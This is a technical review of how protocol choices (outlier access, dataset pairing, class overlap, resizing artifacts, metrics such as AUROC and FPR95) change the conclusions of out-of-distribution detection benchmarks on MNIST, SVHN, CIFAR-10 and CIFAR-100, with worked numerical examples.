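# Benchmarking out-of-distribution confidence across MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100: how the choice of protocol changes the conclusions

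## Classifier confidence, the four datasets and the basic measurements

An image classifier assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits. Researchers build one by training a neural network on thousands of labelled pictures from a collection called the in-distribution dataset. An image from anywhere else is an outlier. The classifier labels outliers too, although it has no basis for doing so. A network trained only on handwritten digits will label a photograph of a frog as a 3 or an 8, sometimes with a probability above 90%. Out-of-distribution detection is the branch of machine learning that tries to identify outliers before anyone acts on their labels. For instance, a diagnostic model should refer an X-ray of an unfamiliar disease to a doctor instead of labelling it as one of the diseases in its training data.

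In most benchmarks in this field, the experimenter trains a classifier on one public dataset, feeds it images from others, and checks whether its confidence, meaning the largest class probability it outputs, is lower on these outliers. Four small datasets are especially common: MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The experimenter must choose which datasets to pair, which images the classifier may see in training, which images may be used afterwards to set the detection rule, and how to score the results. Even when two papers report the same metric on the same pair of datasets, their results may not be comparable, because one method had some contact with the outliers beforehand and the other had none. Such choices can have a large measured effect on which method looks best.

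### From outputs to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier with $K$ classes produces $K$ real numbers, one per class, known as logits. Write $f_k(x)$ for the logit of class $k$ on image $x$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}e^{f_l(x)}}$$

If three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The confidence is the largest probability, 0.67.

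The probabilities always sum to one over the listed classes, so a softmax classifier cannot assign any probability to "none of these". The closest it can come is an equal probability for every class, which means a confidence of 0.1 with ten classes and 0.01 with a hundred. The probabilities also depend only on the gaps between the logits, not on their overall level. Subtracting ten from each logit in the example gives −8, −9 and −10 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the common factor cancels. An image that matches every class badly can therefore get the same confidence as an image that matches one class well, as long as the gaps between the logits are the same.

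The exponential also magnifies those gaps. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 raises the confidence from 0.67 to 0.87. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) explained that high confidence arises so easily because small additions to the logits shift the probabilities a lot, and the probabilities are rarely spread evenly across the classes for an unfamiliar image. Their MNIST classifier was 91% confident, on average, about images of random Gaussian noise.

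*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies a very common family of networks, those built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive values unchanged and replace negative values with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant on each. If an input is multiplied by a larger and larger factor, it eventually stays in one region, the gaps between its logits grow in proportion to the factor, and the confidence tends to 1. Under a mild condition on the weights, this happens for almost every starting input. Real images have bounded pixel values, so the theorem does not directly cover them, and a classifier's confidence on them has to be measured.

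### The four datasets

| Dataset | Content | Size in pixels | Colour | Classes | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 28 × 28 | Grey | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| SVHN | Digits from house-number signs | 32 × 32 | Colour | 10 | 73,257 | 26,032 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of animals and vehicles | 32 × 32 | Colour | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of many kinds of object and scene | 32 × 32 | Colour | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 |

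The MNIST digits began as black-and-white images held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. LeCun, Cortes and Burges explain in *The MNIST Database* that each digit was shrunk to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, then placed with its centre of mass at the middle of a 28-by-28 frame. The shrinking introduced the grey levels. Half the training digits come from Census Bureau employees and half from high-school students, whose writing is harder to recognise, and no writer contributed to both the training set and the test set. The resulting images are highly uniform, each showing one centred digit on a blank background.

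SVHN, short for Street View House Numbers, has the same ten classes as MNIST, but its images look very different. Netzer, Wang and colleagues, in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, ran a detector over Google Street View pictures of urban areas in several countries, paid online workers to transcribe the digits, and resized each digit to 32 by 32 pixels. Fonts, colours and lighting vary widely. The original digits were 9 to 403 pixels tall, so some of the crops are blurry enlargements. The team put human accuracy on the test set at 98.0%. A classifier "trained on SVHN" may have used only the 73,257 standard training images or also the 531,131 easier extra ones, for a total of 604,388, which is worth checking before comparing two SVHN classifiers.

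The two CIFAR datasets contain small colour photographs. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists the ten CIFAR-10 classes as airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck, with 6,000 images of each. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of 600 images each, grouped into 20 superclasses of five. The reptiles superclass, for example, contains crocodile, dinosaur, lizard, snake and turtle.

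CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from a larger collection, 80 Million Tiny Images. Its makers queried image search engines for tens of thousands of English nouns and shrank the results to 32 by 32 pixels. The search term served as a rough label, and for the CIFAR sets, paid students removed the candidate pictures that did not match their class. The two sets therefore share a source, a resolution and a selection method. They have no classes in common, but some are closely related. For example, the "truck" class in CIFAR-10 excludes pickup trucks, which have their own class in CIFAR-100. Under the benchmark's rules, a CIFAR-10 classifier that labels a pickup as a truck with 95% confidence has made a mistake.

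Because both CIFAR sets were drawn from Tiny Images, anyone who uses that collection for additional training data risks training on copies of the CIFAR test images. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) searched for such copies and removed about 24,000 duplicates of CIFAR-10 test images and 60,000 duplicates of CIFAR-100 test images. Each test set has only 10,000 images, so the average test image had several copies or near-copies in Tiny Images. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) recounts that Prabhu and Birhane found racist and misogynistic slurs among the collection's categories. The Next Web reported on 1 July 2020 that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had taken the collection down and urged researchers to delete their copies. The CIFAR sets stayed in circulation, but experiments that used Tiny Images are now hard to repeat exactly.

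A dataset is an outlier set only relative to the in-distribution dataset it is tested against. The May 2026 benchmark *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots* uses CIFAR-10, SVHN and a set of celebrity faces in turn as the in-distribution dataset. For each one, the outliers are the other two plus CIFAR-100 and a set of textures. This gives twelve pairs, and a method can do well on some and badly on others.

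### The baseline detector

A detector is a rule that gives each image a score and flags the image as an outlier when the score crosses a threshold. The simplest one uses the confidence itself as the score. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline for others to beat, and it goes by the name of maximum softmax probability, or MSP. In the notation of *Igeood* (2022), with a threshold $\delta$, the rule is

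$$\text{flag } x \text{ as an outlier if } \max_k\, p_k(x) \le \delta .$$

To evaluate MSP, researchers train a classifier on one dataset in the ordinary way, record its confidence on that dataset's test images and on images from another dataset, and measure how well a threshold separates the two groups. The classifier needs no retraining, and outliers are used only at test time. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with repurposing public datasets, when earlier studies of anomaly detection with deep classifiers had often relied on low-quality or proprietary data. The use of public datasets probably mattered as much as the term. Five years after their work, the survey still described MSP as nontrivial to surpass.

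### Three measurements on eight images

Suppose a classifier gives four in-distribution images confidences of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and four outliers confidences of 0.97, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40.

Mean maximum confidence (MMC) is the average confidence over all images of a dataset, and lower values are better on outliers. The MMC is (0.97 + 0.70 + 0.50 + 0.40) / 4 = 0.64 for the outliers and 0.86 for the in-distribution images.

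AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of in-distribution images accepted against the share of outliers accepted at every possible threshold. As Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, this area equals the probability that a random in-distribution image scores higher than a random outlier. Four in-distribution images and four outliers make 16 pairs. The image at 0.99 scores higher than all four outliers, the images at 0.95 and 0.90 each score higher than every outlier except the one at 0.97, and the image at 0.60 scores higher than two. The in-distribution image therefore has the higher score in 12 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. Many papers report AUROC as a percentage.

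FPR95 is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, and lower is again better. The experimenter lowers the threshold until it accepts 95% of the in-distribution images, then measures the share of outliers it also accepts. With only four in-distribution images, reaching 95% requires accepting all four, so the threshold must be 0.60. The outliers at 0.97 and 0.70 pass, so FPR95 is 0.5.

The outlier MMC depends only on the outliers' confidence values, while AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores across both groups. Squaring all eight confidences lowers the outlier MMC from 0.64 to 0.46 but leaves AUROC and FPR95 unchanged. Raising the confidence of the weakest in-distribution image from 0.60 to 0.75 leaves the outlier MMC unchanged, but it increases AUROC slightly to 13/16, or 0.81, and halves FPR95 to 0.25. FPR95 is very sensitive to the least confident in-distribution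 images because they set the threshold.

The definition above counts in-distribution images as the positives, whereas *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark suite, counts the outliers as the positives. This choice doesn't affect AUROC, but it changes FPR95. Under a literal reading of the *OpenOOD v1.5* convention, the threshold must catch 95% of the outliers, and FPR95 is the share of in-distribution images that it also flags. In the example, catching all four outliers means flagging every image that scores 0.97 or below. That includes three of the four in-distribution images, so FPR95 is 0.75 instead of 0.5.

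The results of Hendrycks and Gimpel show why a benchmark needs more than one of these numbers. Their MNIST classifier had a mean confidence (MMC) of 0.91 on Gaussian noise, but it still separated digits from the noise with an AUROC of 0.90 because it was even more confident on real digits. On notMNIST, a set of letters in printed typefaces, the mean confidence was almost the same, 0.92, but the AUROC fell to 0.85. The two measures can also rank classifiers differently. On SUN, a collection of scene photographs, their CIFAR-100 classifier did better than their CIFAR-10 classifier by MMC (0.56 against 0.72, where lower is better) but worse by AUROC (0.91 against 0.95).

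A classifier with a hundred classes is probably less confident on outliers because it is less confident on in-distribution images as well. In the ordinarily trained networks of Hein and colleagues, mean maximum confidence (MMC) on the in-distribution test set was 0.949 for CIFAR-10 and 0.751 for CIFAR-100. An outlier MMC is therefore hard to interpret without the in-distribution MMC.

### Access to outliers, in training and in tuning

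So far, outliers have appeared only at the end, as test outliers, which are the images on which an experimenter measures the reported result. Many methods also use outliers at one of two earlier stages. The experimenter gives training outliers to the classifier while its weights are still changing, and uses tuning outliers after the weights are fixed to set a detector's adjustable values. A protocol can be strict about one and lax about the other, so the table lists them in separate columns. Its example is a CIFAR-10 classifier with SVHN as the test outliers.

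| Level of access | In training | In tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | CIFAR-10 images only | Nothing to adjust, or adjustment on CIFAR-10 alone |
| Synthetic noise | Noise images join the training batches | Pick the values that best separate CIFAR-10 from noise |
| A different outlier dataset | Photographs from a third dataset join the batches | Pick the values that best separate CIFAR-10 from the third dataset |
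| Other images from the test outlier dataset | SVHN training images join the batches | Pick the values on SVHN images outside the test set |
| The test images themselves | The SVHN test images join the batches | Pick the values that give the best final score |

MSP with ordinary training sits in the top row of both columns. Its FPR95 threshold doesn't change this, because it depends only on in-distribution images. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (2026) is a more typical recent case. It chose the classifier's settings by accuracy on in-distribution images, without outliers. It then chose between MSP and a closely related score, the entropy of the probabilities, by AUROC on a validation set from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. It therefore had no access to outliers in training and used a different outlier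 dataset in tuning. For one of the training objectives, it selected entropy for CIFAR-10 and MSP for CIFAR-100, so even the choice of score can be an adjustable value.

The data used to train a classifier can change the result substantially. Hein and colleagues used a protocol that covered all four datasets and barred both training on a test dataset and tuning for each one separately. They trained two versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier. One was trained only on CIFAR-10. For the other, half of every batch consisted of blurred noise images, on which the classifier was trained to spread its probabilities evenly across the classes. Both had a test error of 8.87%, but against SVHN the first reached an AUROC of 0.850 and the second 0.978. Both results used plain confidence as the score, though a reader who found them in separate papers might well attribute the difference to a better detector.

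Outlier exposure uses the same idea with real images in place of noise, training the classifier to give near-uniform probabilities on a large set of outliers. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) notes that such auxiliary data may include normal examples and may not resemble the anomalies seen at test time. The training outliers can also resemble the test outliers too closely. Zhang and colleagues require the two sets to have no categories in common, arguing that the task otherwise becomes ordinary supervised classification. They concede that the first version of their own benchmark had such an overlap.

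The same suite sets aside 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 categories for choosing detector hyperparameters. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with several earlier works that chose them on the test samples, including the paper that introduced ODIN, a detector that rescales the logits and slightly alters the image. Separate validation outliers have since become common practice, and *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses them too. Other papers tune without real outliers. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tries 32 combinations of three hyperparameter values and keeps the one that best separates in-distribution images from Gaussian noise. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) use no outside images of any kind. They hide some classes of the in-distribution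 dataset from the network and treat those as the outliers, partly because detector rankings can change with the tuning dataset.

Some protocols do not fit neatly into one row of the table. The benchmark of Zhang and colleagues takes its tuning outliers from Tiny ImageNet, which is also one of its test outlier datasets. The tuning outliers therefore come from a different dataset when the test is on SVHN, but from other categories of the same dataset when the test is on Tiny ImageNet, and both results appear under one protocol. Access to outliers can also involve no images. One method compared in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang, 2020) requires only the fraction of a mixed batch that the outliers make up.

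That comparison is useful because it sets methods with quite different access to information side by side and marks the privileged ones. The setting is a hospital that collects unlabelled X-rays for a week, some of which may show a new disease. The proposed method retrains several copies of the classifier on such a mixed batch, teaching each copy to assign the whole batch to a different arbitrary class. Training stops early, and the method treats images on which the copies disagree as likely outliers. It is scored on fresh images from the same mixture, so it has already trained on other images from the test outlier dataset, though without labels identifying them.

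On a hard pair, five classes of CIFAR-10 against the other five, it reached an AUROC of 0.89. An ordinary ensemble of networks with no access reached 0.80, and outlier exposure reached 0.82. None of the three methods with privileged information beat the plain ensemble. The Mahalanobis detector, which scores an image by its distance from the class averages in the network's internal features, reached 0.79 when calibrated with known outliers. A method that used test outliers for tuning reached 0.69, and the one that needed the fraction reached 0.61. More access does not reliably raise the score, so subtracting a standard amount from every result that had help would not correct for it.

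Fitting a detector on images from the outlier dataset used to test it can raise its score substantially. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) fitted detectors on top of CIFAR-100 classifiers in two ways. In the first, they fitted each detector on half the images of each outlier dataset and tested it on the other half. In the second, they fitted it only on outlier datasets other than the one used in the test. The classifiers, in-distribution images and test images were the same in both. A linear rule on the network's internal features reached an average AUROC of 0.945 the first way and 0.747 the second, while a score with no adjustable values reached 0.808 in both. The linear rule therefore beat the untuned score only when it was fitted on other images from the test outlier dataset.

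## Choosing which datasets to pair

The AUROC for a pair of datasets is informative only if the outliers show none of the classifier's own classes and a detector has to use image content to distinguish them from the in-distribution images. Popular pairs fail both checks more often than one might expect. Among the pairs that pass, the AUROC still depends heavily on how closely the outliers resemble the in-distribution images.

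### Class overlap

MNIST and SVHN share the same ten classes, so an SVHN classifier that labels a handwritten 7 as a 7 with 99% confidence is right. A benchmark that uses MNIST as the outlier dataset would still count this as an error. *Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes semantic shift, which introduces new classes, from non-semantic shift, which changes how existing classes look, such as sketches of aeroplanes instead of photographs. The shift from SVHN to MNIST is purely non-semantic.

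Researchers disagree about what a detector should do with such images. Hsu and colleagues want one score that flags both kinds of shift. Zhang and colleagues include a "full-spectrum" test in *OpenOOD v1.5* that counts familiar classes in an unfamiliar style as in-distribution, because blurring a photo of a dog doesn't change its class. By that standard, a benchmark should reward the SVHN classifier for confidently predicting 7.

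STL-10, a set of somewhat larger photographs, shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, excluded that pair. They also excluded CIFAR-100 against CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, because CIFAR-100 has a superclass for people. They noticed some similar classes between Tiny ImageNet and both CIFAR sets, but kept those pairs, partly because earlier papers had used them.

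A short calculation shows how much overlap matters. Suppose a fraction $c$ of the outlier dataset really belongs to the classifier's classes, and the detector scores those images like any other in-distribution images. If the detector is otherwise perfect, it wins every comparison with a true outlier and half of the comparisons with the mislabelled images, so

$$\text{AUROC}=(1-c)+\frac{c}{2}=1-\frac{c}{2},\qquad \text{FPR95}=0.95\,c .$$

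For STL-10 against CIFAR-10, $c$ is about 0.9, so even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 0.55, barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

Tiny ImageNet is a milder case. *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) finds CIFAR-10 classes in 1,207 of Tiny ImageNet's 10,000 test images and in 1,305 of 36,500 images from Places365, a collection of scene photographs. It finds them in only 2 of 10,000 images from LSUN, another scene collection. By the formula, the AUROC ceiling is 0.94 for Tiny ImageNet and 0.98 for Places365. Many published differences between detectors are smaller than the 0.06 lost to overlap alone on Tiny ImageNet.

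The study keeps the overlapping images and relabels them as in-distribution, so a detector must accept them. Zhang and colleagues adopt the study's filtering for *OpenOOD v1.5* but delete the overlapping images, 1,203 from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365. Relabelling makes the task harder because the detector must recognise a CIFAR-10 class in a photograph from a different source.

Which images overlap depends on the in-distribution dataset, so a set that is clean for CIFAR-10 may need more filtering for CIFAR-100. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) filters Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR-100 with WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a tree from general to specific. The paper assigns each CIFAR-100 class a place in the tree by hand, then removes every Tiny ImageNet class at or below one of those places. This removes 42 of the 200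 classes, including school bus, which lies under bus, and bullet train, which lies under train.

*Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* treats all 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images as outliers for CIFAR-10. The pickup trucks are the most doubtful of these outliers. CIFAR-100's buses, camels and wolves resemble CIFAR-10's trucks, horses and dogs but are clearly different things. If the pickups were the only true overlap, $c$ would be 0.01 and the ceiling 0.995, so the pair is usable. The pair is difficult mostly because of resemblance, which is what a benchmark should test.

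Filtering by class name misses objects that the label doesn't mention, such as a horse in a photograph labelled as a field. *Energy-based Hopfield Boosting for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports an FPR95 of 0.043 on Places365 for a CIFAR-10 model, and its authors looked at the 100 Places365 images that the model scored as most familiar. A noticeable number showed horses, cars, dogs, trucks or airplanes, while the 100 least familiar images showed no clear overlap with the CIFAR-10 classes. They conclude that every method should make some errors on this dataset, which is fair, but we can't estimate how many from the top 100 images alone.

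### Format and resizing

MNIST passes the overlap check against CIFAR-10, but its greyscale digits are too easy to tell from colour photographs. A CIFAR-10 classifier takes three colour channels of 32 by 32 pixels, so the experimenter has to enlarge or pad the digits and copy their grey values into all three channels. A one-line program that checks whether the channels are equal will then separate nearly all the digits from the photographs. A high AUROC on this pair is therefore weak evidence that a detector responds to anything specific to digits.

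Zhang, Deng and Zheng (2023) found something similar in a much larger collection, the 200 public image datasets they gathered as outliers for *Unsupervised Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Detection*. With grey medical images as the in-distribution dataset, the MSP detector performed very poorly, with an average FPR95 of 0.956 over 50 outlier datasets. But one dataset in the collection, made up of colour maps, was very easy to detect, which the researchers attribute to colour.

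Resizing leaves subtler traces. Photographs from LSUN and ImageNet are much larger than 32 by 32 pixels, and the researchers who introduced ODIN released shrunken versions that became standard outlier datasets. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, found that a faulty resizing operation had left artificial noise in these images. To show how much it gave away, they built a detector that involves no neural network. It computes the total variation of an image, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels, and measures how far this lies from the average over the $M$ training images:

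$$\mathrm{TV}(x)=\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal N}\lVert x^{(i)}-x^{(j)}\rVert_2^2,\qquad s(x)=\Bigl|\,\mathrm{TV}(x)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{TV}(x_m)\Bigr| .$$

A row of pixels with values 10, 20, 30 and 40 has a total variation of 300, and reordering them as 10, 40, 20 and 30 raises it to 1,400. Noise raises total variation regardless of what the picture shows.

The table gives the AUROC of this smoothness rule with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset, next to three classifiers that use MSP as the detector. The first had ordinary training. SupCLR training pulls images of the same class together in the network's internal features. CSI, Tack and colleagues' method, also teaches the network to tell rotated images from upright ones. "Corrected" means a new version made with a sound resizing operation.

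| Outlier dataset | Smoothness rule | Ordinary training | SupCLR | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, original resizing | 0.957 | 0.907 | 0.928 | 0.963 |
| LSUN, corrected | 0.441 | 0.875 | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| ImageNet, original resizing | 0.905 | 0.883 | 0.914 | 0.962 |
| ImageNet, corrected | 0.528 | 0.874 | 0.905 | 0.924 |
| SVHN | 0.859 | 0.886 | 0.973 | 0.965 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.521 | 0.858 | 0.886 | 0.905 |

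Counting pixel differences beat both the ordinary classifier and SupCLR on the original LSUN images, but did worse than chance on the corrected ones. The fault also inflated some methods' results more than others'. CSI led SupCLR by 0.035 on the original LSUN set and by only 0.005 on the corrected one, where SupCLR's results varied by about 0.015 from run to run. Tack and colleagues also drew new images for the corrected sets and left out four ImageNet classes that overlap with CIFAR-10, so the fault isn't the only difference between the two versions. But a change of subject matter doesn't easily explain why counting pixel differences fell below chance.

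The overlap calculation supports the same conclusion. Hsu and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.982 for the Mahalanobis detector on the resized Tiny ImageNet images, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset. If about 12% of those images show CIFAR-10 classes, a detector that relied only on class could not exceed 0.94. The Mahalanobis detector must therefore have rejected many images of CIFAR-10 classes, probably because of the resizing noise.

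Whether test images are cropped or shrunk can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Hsu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-100 classifier on small crops from LSUN photographs and on shrunken versions of the photographs, with neither ODIN nor the Mahalanobis detector tuned on outliers. ODIN had the higher AUROC on the crops (0.899 against 0.812), but the Mahalanobis detector had the higher AUROC on the shrunken versions (0.966 against 0.930). A results table that lists only "LSUN" therefore leaves the reader unable to tell which detector should come out ahead. The shrunken sets stayed in use even after Tack and colleagues described the fault, appearing in 6 of the 16 dataset pairs on which Tajwar and colleagues compared detectors a year later.

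### Near and far pairs

Some outliers are easy to separate because they look nothing like the training images, which is a better reason than a difference in format. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang and colleagues) groups outlier datasets by content. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are in the near group because both show specific objects, while MNIST, SVHN, Places365 and a set of textures are in the far group. ImageNet's thousand classes leave few kinds of object clearly unrelated, so for ImageNet the paper groups outlier datasets by how well detectors perform on them. This is practical but circular, because if "near" means hard to detect, near outliers are harder to detect by definition.

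SVHN is the usual far partner for CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100 is the usual near one. In the table above, the ordinary classifier scored only slightly better on SVHN (0.886) than on CIFAR-100 (0.858). SupCLR reached 0.973 on SVHN but 0.886 on CIFAR-100, so most of its improvement was on the far pair. It also beat CSI on SVHN but lost to it on CIFAR-100, so if a paper tested only one pair, its choice of pair would determine which of the two methods ranked higher.

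The smoothness rule's results partly explain this. The rule reached 0.859 on SVHN, where nobody has found a resizing fault, because close-up crops of house numbers have different pixel statistics from photographs of animals and vehicles. It performed at chance on CIFAR-100, which shares its source and resolution with CIFAR-10, so a detector must rely mostly on what the pictures show.

Swapping the training and outlier datasets can change the result a great deal, although "near" and "far" suggest a distance that is the same in both directions. Tack and colleagues trained a network on a single CIFAR-10 class at a time and used each of the other classes as outliers. Trained on cars, their method detected trucks with an AUROC of 0.950, but trained on trucks, it detected cars with an AUROC of only 0.723. Similarly, it scored 0.942 when trained on horses and tested against deer, but 0.690 when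 the two were swapped. A detector learns what is typical of its training images, so one trained on a varied class can accept images from a similar but less varied class, even if a detector trained on the less varied class would reject images from the varied one.

The number of training classes also matters. In Hsu and colleagues' experiments, MSP detected SVHN with an AUROC of 0.881 when the classifier was trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.781 when it was trained on CIFAR-100. They suggest that more classes bring more variety, which makes a classifier more likely to treat an unusual image as familiar. Because results depend on the training dataset, a benchmark has to report "CIFAR-10 against SVHN" and "SVHN against CIFAR-10" as separate tests.

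Zhang, Deng and Zheng tested one detector, ODIN, with one CIFAR-10 classifier of 93% accuracy on 150 of their outlier datasets. AUROC ranged from about 0.57 to 1.00, so a researcher could report almost any level of performance for this detector by choosing the datasets.

The hardest outliers for CIFAR-10 were images of faces, drones and monkeys. The researchers guess that faces and monkeys look like the cat and dog classes, and that drones look like airplanes. When they changed the in-distribution dataset to Clothing1M, a collection of clothing photographs, the hard datasets were completely different. A set of leaf images that had been easy became very hard, probably because many of the clothing photographs have white backgrounds. Images of cracks in concrete and images of numbers were easy in both cases.

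Some of the lowest scores in that range may reflect class overlap. When CIFAR-100 was the in-distribution dataset, the researchers removed 53 of the 200 outlier datasets for this reason. They report no such removal for CIFAR-10, although the collection includes ImageNet, which has many images of dogs and trucks, both CIFAR-10 classes. Overlap seems unlikely to explain the scores for faces, though.

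### When SVHN looks more familiar than CIFAR-10

The pairing of CIFAR-10 with SVHN became notorious because a generative model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher likelihoods, on average, to SVHN's images of house numbers. Such a model learns a probability density over whole images, without labels, and the result undermines the seemingly natural method of flagging an image as an outlier if its density is low. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured its density on test images in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and SVHN images 2.389. An image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 dimensions, so the total difference is about 3,300 bits in favour of SVHN.

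Two other families of generative model showed the same reversal, and averaging five separately trained Glow models didn't remove it. The reversal did depend on the training dataset, since a Glow model trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than SVHN images.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the reversal with an approximation. Let $p$ be the model's density, $p^*$ the distribution of the training images and $q$ the distribution of the outliers. If the two distributions have the same mean $x_0$, and $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_{p^*}$ are their covariances, then

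$$\mathbb E_q[\log p]-\mathbb E_{p^*}[\log p]\;\approx\;\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\bigl\{\nabla^2\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{p^*})\bigr\}.$$

The left side is the average log-likelihood of the outliers minus that of the training images. A one-dimensional example shows why it can be positive. Suppose the model is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so that the log density is $-x^2/2$ plus a constant. Training data with variance 1 get an average of −0.5 plus the constant. Other data with the same mean but variance 0.25 get −0.125 plus the constant, which is higher because they are concentrated nearer the peak, even though the model was fitted to the training data.

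SVHN stands in roughly this relation to CIFAR-10, with similar average pixel values and less variation in all three colour channels. Nalisnick and colleagues say that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The explanation predicts that moving an image's pixels towards mid-grey should raise its likelihood, and they found that it did for both datasets. The approximation is crude, and the detailed argument covers only a simplified version of Glow. But the explanation also fits the direction of the effect, since CIFAR-10 doesn't sit inside SVHN.

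Later methods assumed that likelihood mostly reflects how simple an image is, and corrected for that. In the results that Tack and colleagues collect, plain likelihood from PixelCNN++, another generative model, separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.083, far below chance. Correcting for the complexity of each image raised this to 0.929. On CIFAR-100, which is closer to CIFAR-10 than SVHN is, the same correction raised the AUROC only from 0.526 to 0.535. With Glow it helped more on CIFAR-100, raising the AUROC from 0.582 to 0.736, but that was still well below the 0.950 it reached on SVHN.

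An AUROC of 0.083 also means that reversing the rule, to flag images with *high* likelihood, would give an AUROC of 0.917. The reversed rule would be useless as a general detector, and an experimenter could arrive at it only by looking at the test outliers.

The reversal changed how some researchers regard SVHN. Hsu and colleagues added it to their benchmark as a difficult outlier dataset, citing the generative-model results, whereas Zhang and colleagues list it as easy. A pair's difficulty depends partly on the kind of detector.

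### Two toy datasets

Tajwar and colleagues built two small two-dimensional datasets to show why the best kind of detector can depend on which datasets are paired. Each has two in-distribution classes that a straight line separates perfectly. They compared MSP on a linear classifier with a distance-based detector, which scores a point as familiar if it lies close to any training point. Both methods classify the in-distribution test points with 100% accuracy.

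| | Where the outliers lie | AUROC of distance | AUROC of MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | Far from the boundary and from all training points | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Dataset 2 | Near the boundary, close to a few stray training points | 0.325 | 1.00 |

With two classes, the confidence of a linear classifier is $1/(1+e^{-g})$, where $g$ is the gap between the logits and grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary. If the gap is twice the distance, a training point 2 units from the boundary gets a confidence of 0.98, and an outlier 10 units away on the same side gets a confidence above 0.99999. The confidence depends only on which side of the boundary a point is on and how far away it is. Dataset 1 has this geometry, so every outlier gets more confidence than every in-distribution point, and MSP ranks every pair incorrectly. The distance detector ranks every pair correctly because the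 outliers are far from all the training points. Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU networks have the same weakness for inputs scaled far enough from the origin.

In dataset 2 the outliers lie close to the boundary, at 0.2 units, where the gap is 0.4 and the confidence is 0.60. This confidence is lower than for any in-distribution point, so MSP separates the two groups perfectly. The distance detector does worse because the in-distribution points are widely spread. An ordinary test point may have no training point very near it, while a few stray training points lie right beside the outliers, so the detector scores the outliers as familiar. Its AUROC of 0.325 means that it ranks about two in three pairs of an outlier and an in-distribution point in the wrong order.

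Better engineering would not make either detector do best on both datasets, because each already applies its own rule correctly. Real image features have hundreds of dimensions, so nobody can look at where the outliers fall. Still, the toy results make it less surprising that none of the detectors Tajwar and colleagues tested was best on all 16 of their real dataset pairs.

### The case for each kind of pair

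Some researchers favour near pairs because they think these pairs resemble the situations that matter. A diagnostic model is more likely to be given an X-ray of an unfamiliar disease than a photograph of a house number. Tajwar and colleagues cite a proposal by Ahmed and Courville to train on all but one class of a dataset and use the missing class as the outliers, because only semantically similar outliers are of practical interest. This design removes most differences in format, since all the images come from one source.

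Near pairs can also show when a method's success depends on style. Hsu and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 173 classes of object from DomainNet, which has the same classes as photographs, sketches, infographics and quick doodles. ODIN beat MSP in every test that changed the style, including by 0.969 to 0.805 on doodles of unseen classes. MSP beat ODIN by 0.751 to 0.699 on photographs of unseen classes, the only test that changed just the classes.

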